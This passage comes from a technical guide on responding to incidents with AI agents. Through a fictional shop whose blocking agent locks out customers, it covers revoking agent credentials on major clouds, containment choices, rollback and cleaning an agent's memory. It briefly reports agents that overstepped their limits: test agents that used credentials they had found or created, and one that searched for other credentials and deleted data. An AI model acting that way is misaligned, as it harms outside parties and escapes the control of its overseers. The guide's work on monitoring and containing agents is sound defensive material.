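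The agencies were writing about training and evaluation. A developer running a test controls the model, the harness, the machines and the network, and can watch all of them directly. NIST has planned other documents for other situations. MeriTalk reports that these include guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and the AI supply chain, in addition to the update of SP 800-61. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about the workshop report, also lists work on the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that a NIST centre published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorisation standards for agents.

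The reply works well for prompt injection, because ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks and the agencies could reasonably leave them out of a definition meant for agents that act without direction. The reply also explains why deployers get so little attention, but it does not help a deployer who needs advice before the other documents appear.

The document is weaker on victims. The tests in July 2026 harmed an outside company, so victims of training and evaluation fall within the document's subject. Practice 8 and the channel for outside reports help victims only once they know whose agent to complain about, which Hugging Face did not know for a week. An identity layer would also have suited the agencies' main audience, because OpenAI's agents repeatedly used credentials they had found or created.

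### CISA's guidance on attackers' agents

CISA published separate guidance for organisations under attack, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, dated 30 November 2026 and sent to subscribers the next day. It covers software such as ARTEX and PentAGI, which intruders use to automate parts of an attack with AI agents. These agents follow an adversary's instructions, so their actions fall outside the October definition. An organisation hit by an agent of unknown origin can still use much of the advice, because the first steps do not depend on who sent the agent or why.

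CISA says that these tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. It says it has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but doesn't give a number. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that a day after the alert's date, the FBI's director publicised Countershift, a six-step programme intended partly to help organisations respond faster and report intrusions immediately.

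To speed up containment, CISA wants organisations to name the people who may act during an incident and to approve and test their actions beforehand. It also says teams should rehearse their playbooks and practise preserving disks, files and memory quickly. CISA sets no time limit for containment. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, also identifies advance authorisation as a main point of the guidance.

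Advance approval addresses a delay that better detection cannot remove. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the vendor Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. At that pace, an hour's deliberation would give them 52 minutes to use the credentials. Elastic's representative concludes that defenders must automate too, which would also benefit the company commercially. Roth prefers to remove services and credentials that nobody needs, so that attackers have less to reach.

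Pressure for speed makes an agent like the shop's more attractive, but it also makes the agent's mistakes more likely to reach customers. CISA recommends watching for high-volume bursts of activity, but a mobile gateway used by thousands of customers can also produce them. The shop should therefore follow CISA's requirement to test containment actions beforehand, and find out whom a type of block would lock out before approving it.

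CISA also advises organisations to watch for disabled security tools. If the shop puts its agent into read-only mode, this monitoring may raise an alarm, so whoever stops the agent should immediately tell the people who handle the alerts.

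## What response teams prepare before an incident

To follow CISA's advice to approve containment actions beforehand, a team must know what its agent can reach and what will break when the agent stops. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Saul explained how to find this out. In his experience, the AWS customers who respond fastest when AI is involved have listed the identities their AI systems use, collected the records an investigation will need, and decided how to contain each system. These customers don't have more tools or bigger teams than others.

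Saul gives no numbers. The well-prepared customers may also have simpler systems or more experienced staff, which would make them faster anyway. But his advice suits the online shop because it is meant for companies that run AI systems in their daily business.

### An inventory entry for the blocking agent

Saul names six kinds of non-human identity that an AI system can create: service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens (which let one program use another on someone's behalf), trust relationships between agents, credentials for the software that builds and releases programs, and secrets held by the software that coordinates agents. He wants operators to record the business function each identity supports, so responders know what will stop working when they revoke it. Each identity also needs a human owner who understands both the technology and the business.

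For the shop's agent, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | API key that the agent uses to write to the production deny list |
| Business function | Keeps password-guessing programs away from the login page, through which all sales pass |
| Owner | Head of network security; the security shift leader is the deputy |
| Permissions | Add entries to the production deny list |
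| Worst effect on the business | Can lock out 20,000 customers in ten minutes |
| Normal behaviour | About 200 blocks a day, nearly all of single addresses, from one machine |
| How to revoke it | Disable the key in the firewall program, then send a test request and confirm that the program refuses it |
| Effect of revoking it | New blocks stop; existing ones stay until they expire; fixed firewall rules keep working |
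| Last test | Date, name of the tester and minutes taken |

The figure of 20,000 customers assumes that the agent may block 20 addresses in ten minutes and that 1,000 customers share each address. If the entry included only the technical fact that the key can write to a list, a responder might not see why that is dangerous.

The permissions listed in the inventory should come from a test or from the provider's records. Crane believed that his token only managed web domains, and an inventory based on his memory would have repeated the error. The SANS Institute suggests a quick check of the whole inventory by picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach.

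### Records for the investigation

Saul warns that if nobody collected a record before the incident, it will not exist afterwards. His list of records to collect includes the prompts sent to the model and its replies, the history of model versions, and traces of the agent's decisions. In *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026), Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte in Italy add the agent's tool calls, its searches for information, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction.

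Some of these records are missing unless the operator turns them on. According to AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads*, Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models, does not log prompts and replies by default. The standard activity log would show that the shop's agent called the model at 14:01, but not the prompt or the reply. Without the prompt, investigators could not tell whether the agent had misread ordinary traffic or followed instructions planted by an attacker. The operator should also set an alert for anyone who switches this logging off.

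Even complete records are hard to use if each system keeps its own. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend giving all the steps of one task a shared identifier. If the firewall program stores this identifier with each deny-list entry, a responder who finds a mistaken block can run one search to find the traffic records, model reply and tool request that led to it.

Saul also recommends a reference card that lists, for each business function, the questions an investigator may ask, the record that holds each answer and the query that retrieves it. A line for the shop's login page might read: "What did the agent read before it blocked this address? Prompt log; search for the address in the ten minutes before the block." Analysts should practise these searches, since an untested query may fail when they need it.

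He advises operators to keep records for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect an incident, starting with the most important systems. Relying on the average is risky. If a company detects nine incidents after one day and a tenth after 200 days, its average is about 21 days. Keeping records for 21 days would be enough for the first nine incidents, but records from the start of the tenth would be deleted long before the company detected it.

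To meet privacy obligations, Meghnagi and colleagues would treat the logs as an archive of sensitive data, with restricted access, a fixed retention period and masking where possible. Masking is awkward for a blocking agent because the customer's IP address is the main evidence. The shop could replace each address with a code that stays the same throughout the logs, and let only investigators convert the codes back.

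### When containment does more damage than the fault

Saul says that customers often improvise containment, and that this can do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent mid-task can leave other systems with incomplete data. Restoring an earlier version of a model can break services that depend on the newer one. Isolating a vector store, a database that an AI system searches for related text, can take down production if a customer-facing service reads from it. In each case, nobody had worked out beforehand which business functions relied on the component.

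The same can happen at the shop if the agent blocks an address in two steps, first adding it to the deny list and then setting when the block expires. If someone stops the agent between the steps, a block meant to last 15 minutes becomes permanent. The shop can avoid this by having the firewall program accept only requests that contain both the address and the expiry time.

Saul gives no example and does not say how often this happens, but a kill switch did bring down part of Cloudflare's network on 5 December 2025, though no AI agent was involved. The warning is a reason to plan containment before an outage, not to hesitate during one. Saul also asks what harm doing nothing would cause, and for the shop that harm grows every minute.

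### A decision tree and the people who accept the cost

For each component of an AI system, Saul wants a decision tree that sets out the possible containment actions, what each would cost the business and who may accept that cost. Incident responders, machine-learning engineers and business managers should check it together. A short tree for the blocking agent could have four questions:

1. Does a count made outside the agent show that the firewall is refusing logged-in customers?
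   - No: leave the agent running and keep investigating.
   - Yes: go to question 2.
2. Is a real attack under way?
   - No, or nobody can tell: put the agent into read-only mode and go to question 4.
   - Yes: go to question 3.
3. Can the firewall's fixed rules hold off the attack without the agent?
   - Yes: put the agent into read-only mode and go to question 4.
   - No: let the agent propose blocks, have an analyst approve each one, and go to question 4. If attackers still get into many accounts, ask for permission to close the login page.
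4. Do blocks that nobody approved still appear?
   - No: keep the agent in its restricted mode and start removing the wrong blocks.
   - Yes: revoke all of the agent's keys.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 logins an hour, one in five leads to an order, and the average order is $50. Wrongly blocking 5 per cent of customers then costs the shop about $5,000 an hour in sales.

| Action | Cost to the shop | Who may accept it |
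|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | About $5,000 an hour while the wrong blocks last | On-call analyst, for 15 minutes at most |
| Read-only mode | No new automatic blocks, so an attacker may get into some accounts | On-call analyst |
| Approval of every block | A slower defence, and an analyst who can do nothing else | Security shift leader |
| Revoking all keys | Possibly half-finished changes, and failures in any other program that uses the same keys | Head of network security |
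| Closing the login page | About $100,000 an hour | Head of online sales |

Saul recommends assigning authority by business impact as well as technical severity. Closing the login page may take only one settings change, but it costs 20 times as much as a mistaken block, so an analyst should not make that decision alone. Everyone listed in the table also needs a deputy, or the shop may lose an hour of sales while it tries to wake someone up.

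The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) assigns responsibility differently. In its sample table, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries out the shutdown, legal staff give advice and the communications team is kept informed. The table has no column for the manager whose business will suffer. This is faster because one person can decide, but that person may not know what the shutdown will cost. The coalition, a project of the standards body OASIS, tells organisations to adapt the table. The shop can combine the two approaches by having its head of sales agree to the limits beforehand and letting the incident commander act within them.

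The agreement should also cover an automatic switch to read-only mode when the agent's monitor fails. A person would still have to decide on more disruptive actions during the incident.

### The In-Q-Tel and Japanese approaches

In-Q-Tel's guidebook dates from 2024, before many companies ran agents. In it, Brennen defines an AI incident as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. The definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm, so it covers the shop's outage more easily than definitions that depend on an attacker or a broken rule.

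Saul's decision tree mostly helps in the first minutes, while Brennen's short-term containment plan has to last for the weeks of an investigation. The shop needs both, because read-only mode may be acceptable for an afternoon but leave too few defences for three weeks. For the longer period, the shop might bring in an extra analyst each night or make customers pass an additional login check.

Most of the nine topics in Brennen's proposed policy concern people. The policy should say who takes part in the response, makes decisions, is accountable, communicates with whom, and later revises the procedures. She also asks for guidance on triage, which means deciding how urgent an incident is. Meghnagi and colleagues describe one triage method from OWASP, a software security group. The team rates an incident from 1 to 4 in five categories: the AI's performance, data, availability, reputation and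 finance, and the effort of repair. The highest rating becomes the overall severity. If the shop's outage scores 2, 1, 4, 3 and 1, its severity is 4, whereas an average of 2.2 would make a complete loss of service look moderate.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) concentrates on the technology. It judges a system by its observability, meaning how well people can follow the AI's behaviour and the reasons for it, and its controllability, meaning how narrowly they can limit the harm. Operators need both, because the outage will grow if they can see a wrong block but can't stop the agent, and they will probably shut down too much if they can stop the agent but can't see what went wrong.

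The institute therefore wants operators to be able to isolate the smallest faulty part of an agent, such as one external connection or its ability to write to memory. Nimura, the institute's chief researcher, adds that people should take over the work of the isolated part. At the shop, the firewall program could let the agent block single addresses but not ranges, and an analyst could handle the ranges. This keeps more of the defence running than read-only mode does, but it is riskier if the team has misjudged which part is at fault.

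In the institute's design, an AI "incident judge" infers the cause of a failure and selects the smallest sufficient containment action from a list prepared in advance. The list limits what the judge can do, but the judge may still pick the wrong action. Saul, by contrast, wants someone with authority to accept the business cost. Whether an AI judge should make the decision depends largely on how easily the shop could reverse the action. It could reasonably switch the agent to read-only mode, since a person can undo that in seconds. Closing the login page is less suitable for an AI judge because the shop may never recover the lost sales.

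All three approaches build on ordinary incident response and have teams make the difficult decisions before an incident. Saul adds business costs and the authority to accept them, Brennen adds a plan for a long investigation, and the Japanese institute adds partial shutdown. Their evidence is thin, and none of them reports a trial that compares prepared teams with unprepared ones. Saul relies on his team's work with customers, and Brennen on case studies, exercises and a count of past incidents. The Japanese institute calls its system a conceptual framework and illustrates it with hypothetical cases, in which the well-equipped company's success is part of the scenario, not an observed result.

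Such a comparison would be hard to make from public records. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University says in NIST's workshop programme that documentation of AI incidents often relies on second-hand accounts and leaves out details of the systems involved.

### Drills

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident while a facilitator gives them new information. Nobody touches a real system, so the exercise is cheap and safe. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-plays, including one in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool used to judge whether a politically explosive video is fake. SeaGL's *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (2025) describes a free alternative, an AI-themed expansion of the card game Backdoors and Breaches.

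Saul wants machine-learning engineers and business managers at the table. The engineers often know best how to restore a model, but they may never have taken part in an incident response. For the shop, an hour's exercise could run as follows:

| Minute | What participants learn | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fifteen customers have complained about failed logins, but the servers report no errors | Suspect a block, not a fault in the login page |
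| 10 | The agent reports that it has stopped a large attack | Check this with a source other than the agent |
| 15 | The head of network security is on a flight | Find the deputy |
| 25 | The agent is in read-only mode, but customers still cannot log in | Look for existing blocks in every environment |
| 40 | A real password-guessing attack begins | Protect the login page without the agent |
| 50 | The payment provider reports failed connections | Search the deny list for the provider's addresses and explain what happened |

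The attack at minute 40 of the exercise is based on the SANS Institute's suggestion that teams rehearse two or more serious incidents at once. The facilitator should record how long each step takes and which facts nobody could find. If the team needs 20 minutes to find out who is authorized to stop the agent, the decision tree is incomplete or nobody knows where it is.

The shop needs a practical drill with a harmless block, because a conversation cannot show whether the kill switch works. It could rent a server from a hosting company, use the server's address for a pretend customer, and have an engineer block that address with the agent's key. Nobody else should be using the address. The team would then measure how long it takes for an alert to fire, for someone to find the reason for the block, and for the pretend customer to be able to log in again. Nimura likewise recommends recreating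 past incidents, because repeating the tests from before deployment is not enough.

Few results from exercises for AI incidents have been published. CISA's first AI exercise brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft site for four hours, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They worked through a simulated attack on a system that used AI, which is a different problem from an authorised agent's mistake. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says the two exercises helped refine the playbook, and they may well have. These accounts give no response times, error counts or comparison between the two groups, so it is unknown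 whether the exercises made anyone faster in a real incident.

### An agent that repairs its own mistakes

Even a well-drilled team is slower than an agent, so researchers have tried letting the agent respond to its own incidents. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that checks for harm after each step the agent takes. Each of its rules specifies which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident, described in ordinary language, and how to contain the incident and repair the damage.

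In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. A rule for the tool it used makes the agent check whether it has exposed a sensitive file. The agent finds the copy, deletes it, confirms that no others remain in the folder and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule against plans that copy system files into users' folders. From then on, the system checks the agent's plans against this rule before the agent acts and blocks any that break it.

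The researchers tested three agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated household, and one used a web browser. Their tasks came from existing collections of risky situations, such as deleting sensitive files, putting a fork in a microwave or opening a fraudulent email. Xiao and colleagues judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the agent had responded properly. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

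| Agent | Tasks that led to an incident | Incidents detected | Incidents repaired | Incidents followed by an effective new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 of 750 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 143 of 250 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 of 210 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The code agent's 100% repair rate excludes nearly four-fifths of its incidents, which the researchers classed as irreversible. A check that runs after a step is too late if the agent has already deleted a file or posted it online. The code agent's checks also took about seven seconds on average and its repairs another ten, while the whole deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

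To look for false alarms, the researchers gave the household agent 50 safe tasks and the browser agent 35. The system flagged none of them. But the browser agent completed only eight of its tasks, so many attempts may have ended before anything could trigger a false alarm. The researchers did not test the code agent this way. With no false alarms in 50 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. For an agent that makes 200 blocks a day, that would be up to 12 false alarms daily. The checks also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer.

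One comparison supports writing repair instructions in advance. When the researchers removed these instructions and let each agent work out its own repair, the household agent's success rate fell from 92 to 81 per cent and the browser agent's from 98 to 77 per cent. (These rates differ slightly from the totals above, partly because the browser figure counts only detected incidents.) Repairs also took about 30 per cent longer. The subjects were AI agents, not human responders, but the guidance for human teams includes no such direct test of prepared against improvised repair.

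As rules against recurrence accumulated, the code agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds of the same 100 tasks. The researchers do not report whether the rules also blocked safe tasks in later rounds. At the shop, a rule written after one wrong block might stop the agent from blocking real attackers who behave similarly.

The system would probably do worse on unfamiliar incidents than it did in these tests, because the researchers wrote the detection rules from the test collections' risk categories. An operator has no such list of the mistakes its agent will make. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, with some of the risky tasks as examples, detection fell to 85 per cent for the code agent and 89 per cent for the browser agent. Some of GPT-5's repair instructions were impossible to follow, such as one to restore a deleted file.

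The main weakness is that the agent that made the mistake also has to find and repair it. The shop's agent blocks a mobile gateway because it misclassifies the traffic as an attack. If a rule then requires the agent to check whether it has blocked legitimate customers, it may answer no because of the same error. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, but this would not help if the agent is confident and wrong.

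Self-repair also requires wider permissions, because the shop's agent would need to delete entries from the deny list to undo its blocks. A mistaken repair could then readmit real attackers. The shop can keep the check but give it to a separate program that counts refused customers. That program could remove only the blocks the agent had added in the past hour, following instructions that engineers had written and tested beforehand.

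## A response plan for an agent that blocks addresses everywhere

In this fictional incident, a password-guessing attack hits the online shop from hundreds of addresses. The usual cap on the agent's blocks would leave most of those addresses unblocked, so an analyst lifts the cap and the ban on blocking whole ranges, and lets each block last a day. At 14:00 the agent starts adding entries to the deny list. A deployment pipeline, software that copies settings to running systems, sends every entry to the firewalls in development, testing and production.

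By 14:06 the agent has added 412 entries. The shop receives 10,000 requests a second, and the production firewall refuses 2,600 of them:

| What the agent blocked | Entries | Requests refused per second | Per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges | 9 | 2,100 | 233 |
| Single addresses of customers and partners | 31 | 300 | 10 |
| Single addresses with independent evidence of attack | 372 | 200 | 0.5 |

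Evidence is independent if it comes from somewhere other than the agent, such as a server log showing one address trying thousands of accounts. The example assumes that all 2,100 requests from the wide ranges are legitimate. Just under 10 per cent of the entries (40 of 412) are wrong, but they account for 92 per cent of the refused requests. An operator that scored the agent by entries would therefore rate it 90 per cent accurate during the outage.

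The team has practised for this and responds quickly:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent adds its first entry |
| 14:02 | An alert for refused logged-in customers pages the on-call analyst |
| 14:05 | The analyst denies the agent permission to write rules |
| 14:06 | The denial takes effect, and the agent's entries stop |
| 14:07 | Engineers pause the pipeline and the agent's job queue, then copy the deny lists |
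| 14:12 | They remove the nine wide ranges in production |
| 14:14 | The removal has reached every part of the firewall |
| 14:30 | They finish removing the 31 customer and partner addresses |

### Taking away the agent's write access

At 14:05, the analyst removes the agent's permission to write rules before anyone unblocks the customers. The agent is adding about 69 entries a minute, so it could block all nine ranges again in about eight seconds.

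On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program usually takes on a role and receives temporary credentials for a session. A session lasts one hour by default and up to 12 if the operator allows it, according to AWS. The credentials stay valid until they expire, so an analyst who only prevents the agent from signing in again may leave it able to write rules for hours. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to stop it sooner. AWS checks permissions at every request, so a policy that denies an action also blocks that action in sessions that have already begun.

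Such a policy can deny everything or name particular actions. If the analyst denies only changes to address lists, the agent can still read logs and recommend blocks. This should make the agent read-only in effect, though AWS does not describe it as a read-only mode for agents. The denial has to be explicit, because deleting the agent's old permission is not always enough. For example, if the deny list is a file in a storage bucket, the bucket may have its own policy that gives the agent access. AWS also warns that a policy change can need a few minutes to take effect. Here it takes one minute, and the agent adds about 69 more entries in that time.

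To cut the agent off completely, the team can revoke its sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says that this denies all access to anyone who took on the role before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it. Sessions that start later are unaffected, and an agent's software often renews its credentials automatically. If the analyst revokes the sessions at 14:05:00, the agent could be writing rules again soon after 14:05:30. So the team must also keep a denial on the role or stop the software from taking it on. Revoking sessions has no effect on permanent keys, and it cuts off every other person and program that uses the role.

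Google Cloud cannot revoke the access tokens it issues to service accounts, which are accounts for programs. A token works for up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the operator has extended it, even after someone deletes the key that produced it. The analyst can block the token by disabling the service account, but every program that uses the account then immediately loses access. A deny policy can be narrower and leaves the account intact for the investigation. Creating one requires an organisation-level role, so the shop has to give its on-call analysts that role beforehand.

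It seems safest to remove the agent's rights on the firewall as well as disabling its identity, because disabling the identity may not stop the agent immediately. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says that a disabled agent can no longer sign in or receive tokens, so a token issued earlier may keep working until it expires. This effect is narrower than the one Microsoft claims in a post, that disabling an agent blueprint, the template for a class of agents, "instantly shuts down all associated agents". Microsoft can cancel some programs' tokens immediately, but its *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits this to requests to Microsoft Graph, its interface to data such as users and mail. That probably excludes firewall changes. Microsoft also says that its sign-in service can't directly revoke a session that another application has issued.

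### Other programs that can write to the list

The pipeline keeps its own copy of the deny list. If engineers correct only the firewall, the pipeline may restore all 412 entries the next time it runs. They should pause the pipeline, correct its copy, correct the firewall, and compare the two before restarting it. This order is an inference from how such pipelines usually work, not a provider's instruction. Pausing the pipeline also delays other changes, including security patches, so it helps if the firewall settings have their own pipeline.

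The agent may also have left block requests in a queue. Engineers should stop the program that carries them out but keep the requests, because they show what the agent was about to do. The separate job that removes expired blocks, which AWS offers as an add-on for its web application firewall, should keep running.

Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, may have their own sessions. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), one role can take on another, and the session name may change each time. Instead of relying on the session name, an operator can attach a "source identity" to the first session. AWS says nobody can change this label afterwards and it carries over to later roles. A denial based on it should therefore stop the sub-agents too, but only if the operator attached the label before the incident and puts the denial on every role the sub-agents use.

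Microsoft's blueprints serve a similar purpose. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that an administrator can disable one without affecting the others. Disabling the blueprint disables them all. A company can also block every agent identity at once. Microsoft advises testing such a block in report-only mode, which shows what the block would have stopped. The shop should run this test during a drill, since there will be no time in an outage. The block will probably miss agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools, because these may have ordinary application accounts instead of agent identities.

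Next, the engineers check whether the agent gave itself another way in. Google Cloud suggests searching the audit logs for keys and accounts created during the incident, and for actions the compromised identity took while impersonating another account.

Finally, the engineers watch the list. At its earlier pace, the agent would have added 137 entries in two minutes, so two minutes without a new entry is good evidence that it has stopped. A job that runs once an hour could still add more, so they also need to read the schedules.

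### When read-only mode is better than a kill switch

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends responding to an AI tool that misuses its access by disabling its tools or making them read-only, requiring approval for high-impact actions, and revoking its credentials. It also says containment should be reversible and should stop ongoing harm first. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also allow responses short of stopping the agent completely, since they ask for ways to "block, contain, or terminate" its activity.

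Read-only mode suits the shop because the attack is real and the agent was right about 372 addresses. The agent can keep suggesting single addresses while an analyst checks each one against the server logs. The analyst should not rely on the agent's explanations, which come from the same reasoning that produced the nine ranges. A kill switch would end the suggestions and might interrupt a change halfway through.

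The kill switch is better than read-only mode if the agent has searched for other credentials, as the one at PocketOS did, or if entries keep appearing and nobody can find their source. It is also better if reading alone can do harm, for example because the agent is sending customers' data to an outside address. The team should also use the kill switch if it cannot confirm that read-only mode works. An engineer can check this by using the agent's role to try to add an unused address to the testing list. If the entry appears, the agent can still write.

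### When the firewall refuses staff as well

One of the nine ranges contains the office's address. The company changed internet providers in the spring, and the never-block list still has the old address. Staff may be able to open the cloud provider's control panel from the office, because the panel is not behind the shop's firewall. But if they have to sign in through a company server that the firewall protects, they cannot sign in from the office.

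Responders should first try their ordinary accounts over a mobile phone connection. Two phones on different networks are better than one, since the agent may have blocked a mobile provider too. If they still can't reach the sign-in system, they need break-glass access. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends ordinary temporary access for most incidents and an emergency route for when sign-in fails, including through misconfiguration or human error. AWS's *Break glass access* says every use of that route should set off an alarm.

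An emergency access route can depend on the same system as the normal one. AWS describes a fallback for when its central login service fails, but the fallback still relies on the customer's external identity provider. If the shop's firewall is blocking staff from that provider, the fallback fails for the same reason as the normal login. Break-glass credentials also don't help if the firewall blocks the connection, so the shop should test them over the mobile connection that staff would use in an emergency.

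### Removing the wide ranges before the other entries

The shop removes the nine ranges first. That restores 2,100 of the 2,400 wrongly refused requests, or 87.5 per cent, and keeps all 372 blocks backed by evidence. Removing all 412 entries, for example by restoring the list from 13:59, would be the simplest repair and would help every blocked customer at once, but it would also readmit 200 attack requests a second.

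| Stage | Incident entries in force | Legitimate requests refused per second | Attack requests refused per second | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 412 | 2,400 | 200 | 2,600 |
| After removing the ranges | 403 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| After removing the 31 addresses | 372 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| If the team removes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges are also the easiest to find. A script takes less than a second to pick out every entry that covers more than one address. Separating the 31 from the 372 takes until 14:30, because people have to compare the remaining 403 addresses with orders, partner records and server logs.

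In those 16 minutes, the firewall refuses another 288,000 legitimate requests. If the team had removed everything at 14:14 and restored the 372 good blocks at 14:30, it would have let in 192,000 attack requests. If each were a password guess and one in 1,000 succeeded, the attacker would have got into 192 accounts. Many of the refused requests are automatic retries from phones, so the shop accepts the longer wait for a minority of its customers.

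Removing everything is the better choice if other defences, such as an extra login check, can stop the attack, if nobody can sort the entries, or if the evidence for the 372 turns out to come only from the agent. The selective method may also let some attackers back in, because a real range may contain attackers that have no separate entry. To limit this risk, engineers can move the nine ranges to a rule that only logs their requests, and then block any single address that starts guessing passwords.

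### Editing the list safely

According to AWS's *UpdateIPSet*, updating an address list in its web application firewall replaces the whole list. If the list had 5,000 entries before the incident and has 5,412 now, the engineer has to submit all 5,403 that should remain. If she submits only the 403 she has been reviewing, the 5,000 older blocks disappear. The service also accepts an empty list, which would unblock every address on it. A second engineer should therefore compare the new list with the old one and confirm that exactly nine entries are missing.

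Each time someone reads the list, the service returns a lock token that identifies the list's current state. An update with an old token fails because the list has changed since it was read. This keeps the engineer from overwriting another change. A failure at 14:12 is also a warning that something is still changing the list, though it may only be the job that removes expired blocks. She should read the list again and repeat her edit on the new copy. If she sent her old copy with a new token, the update would pass the check and could undo the other change.

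Changes take from a few seconds to several minutes to spread, and AWS warns that a newly added address may be blocked in one area while still allowed in another. Removals presumably spread just as unevenly, so a customer in one city may get through at 14:12 while a customer in another city fails at 14:13. The engineers should wait a few minutes before concluding that the edit has failed.

### Rollback in each environment

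Production comes first because it is the only environment with customers. Development and testing can wait as long as the pipeline stays paused and cannot copy their blocklists back into production.

The three environments need different repairs. Nobody outside the company can reach the development system, so engineers can restore its list from 13:59 and lose nothing. The testing system has a public address, and an attacker who fails in production may try it next, so the engineers keep its 372 well-founded blocks and remove the other 40. They compare all three lists with the pipeline's copy before the pipeline restarts.

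A corrected rule may not apply to connections that are already open. AWS's *Using flow flush operations in Network Firewall* describes a firewall that handles each connection under the rules in force when it began, so a customer's phone that keeps retrying over an old connection might stay blocked. Engineers can flush such connections, which makes the firewall treat them as new. AWS's *start-flow-flush* advises first checking the stream exception policy, which covers traffic that the firewall picks up in the middle of a connection. If that policy drops such traffic, a flush could disconnect customers whose connections were working. Engineers can limit the risk by flushing only connections from the nine ranges. A web application firewall inspects each request separately, so it should not need this step.

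### Gradual return and checks from outside

Unblocking all nine ranges raises accepted traffic from 7,400 requests a second to 9,500, an increase of 28 per cent. If the login system is close to its limit, engineers can unblock three ranges at a time. If each group adds 700 requests a second and the team waits three minutes between groups, the firewall refuses 378,000 more legitimate requests than it would if all nine ranges were unblocked together. The range with the office's address belongs in the first group because the staff there are needed for the repair.

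Tests from inside the company's network may bypass the firewall, so they are little evidence that customers can connect. The team should test from the mobile networks that the agent had blocked, and ask a partner to repeat a transaction that failed. A tester should complete a purchase, because a page can load from a nearby cache even when the shop's servers are unreachable.

Engineers can use the number of refused requests to check each edit. It should fall from 2,600 a second to about 500 after they remove the ranges, and to about 200 at the end. If it drops to zero, the attacker may have given up, but more likely somebody has emptied the list. An engineer should check that the firewall still refuses some of the 372 addresses.

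### Correcting what the agent remembers

The firewall is now correct, but the agent's memory may still list the nine ranges as hostile. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents that change their own memory, tools or procedures as they gain experience, points out that blocking a harmful action does not repair the stored information behind it. Showing that a system has recovered is harder than showing that an attack works, which takes only one success, because the team has to consider every place where the bad information could take effect again.

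This is hard because one wrong note can lead to others. Suppose the agent wrote that 203.0.113.0/24 belongs to an attacker, later summarised several such notes as "repeated logins from mobile networks are usually hostile", and then saved a procedure for blocking a whole range after four bad addresses. An engineer who searches the memory for the blocked addresses will find the original note but not the summary or the procedure.

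Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair such derived information, or on how agents behave once they start learning again. The following procedure is therefore an inference:

1. Copy the whole memory as evidence.
2. Find the notes that the agent read just before it requested the nine ranges, and trace them to the oldest one that is wrong. It may be weeks old.
3. Restore the memory from before that note. Keep everything newer where the agent cannot read it.
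4. Let a person return useful notes one at a time, such as the evidence about the 372 addresses.
5. Repeat this for any memory that sub-agents share, and for saved procedures and instructions.

If the notes don't record what they were based on, engineers cannot trace them and should discard everything since the last version they trust.

A new note saying "never block mobile networks" is weak protection, like any other instruction to a model. Chen and colleagues distinguish whether information may be stored from whether it may influence an action. The shop can apply this by letting the agent consult its memory when it decides what to investigate, while the firewall program accepts a block only with log entries from the past ten minutes. The agent could then no longer block an address range based on an old memory alone.

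The engineers then replay the traffic from 14:00 and look at what the agent proposes. They should repeat the test a week after the restart, by which time the agent will have written new notes and may have reached the same conclusion again.

### Messages, roles and evidence

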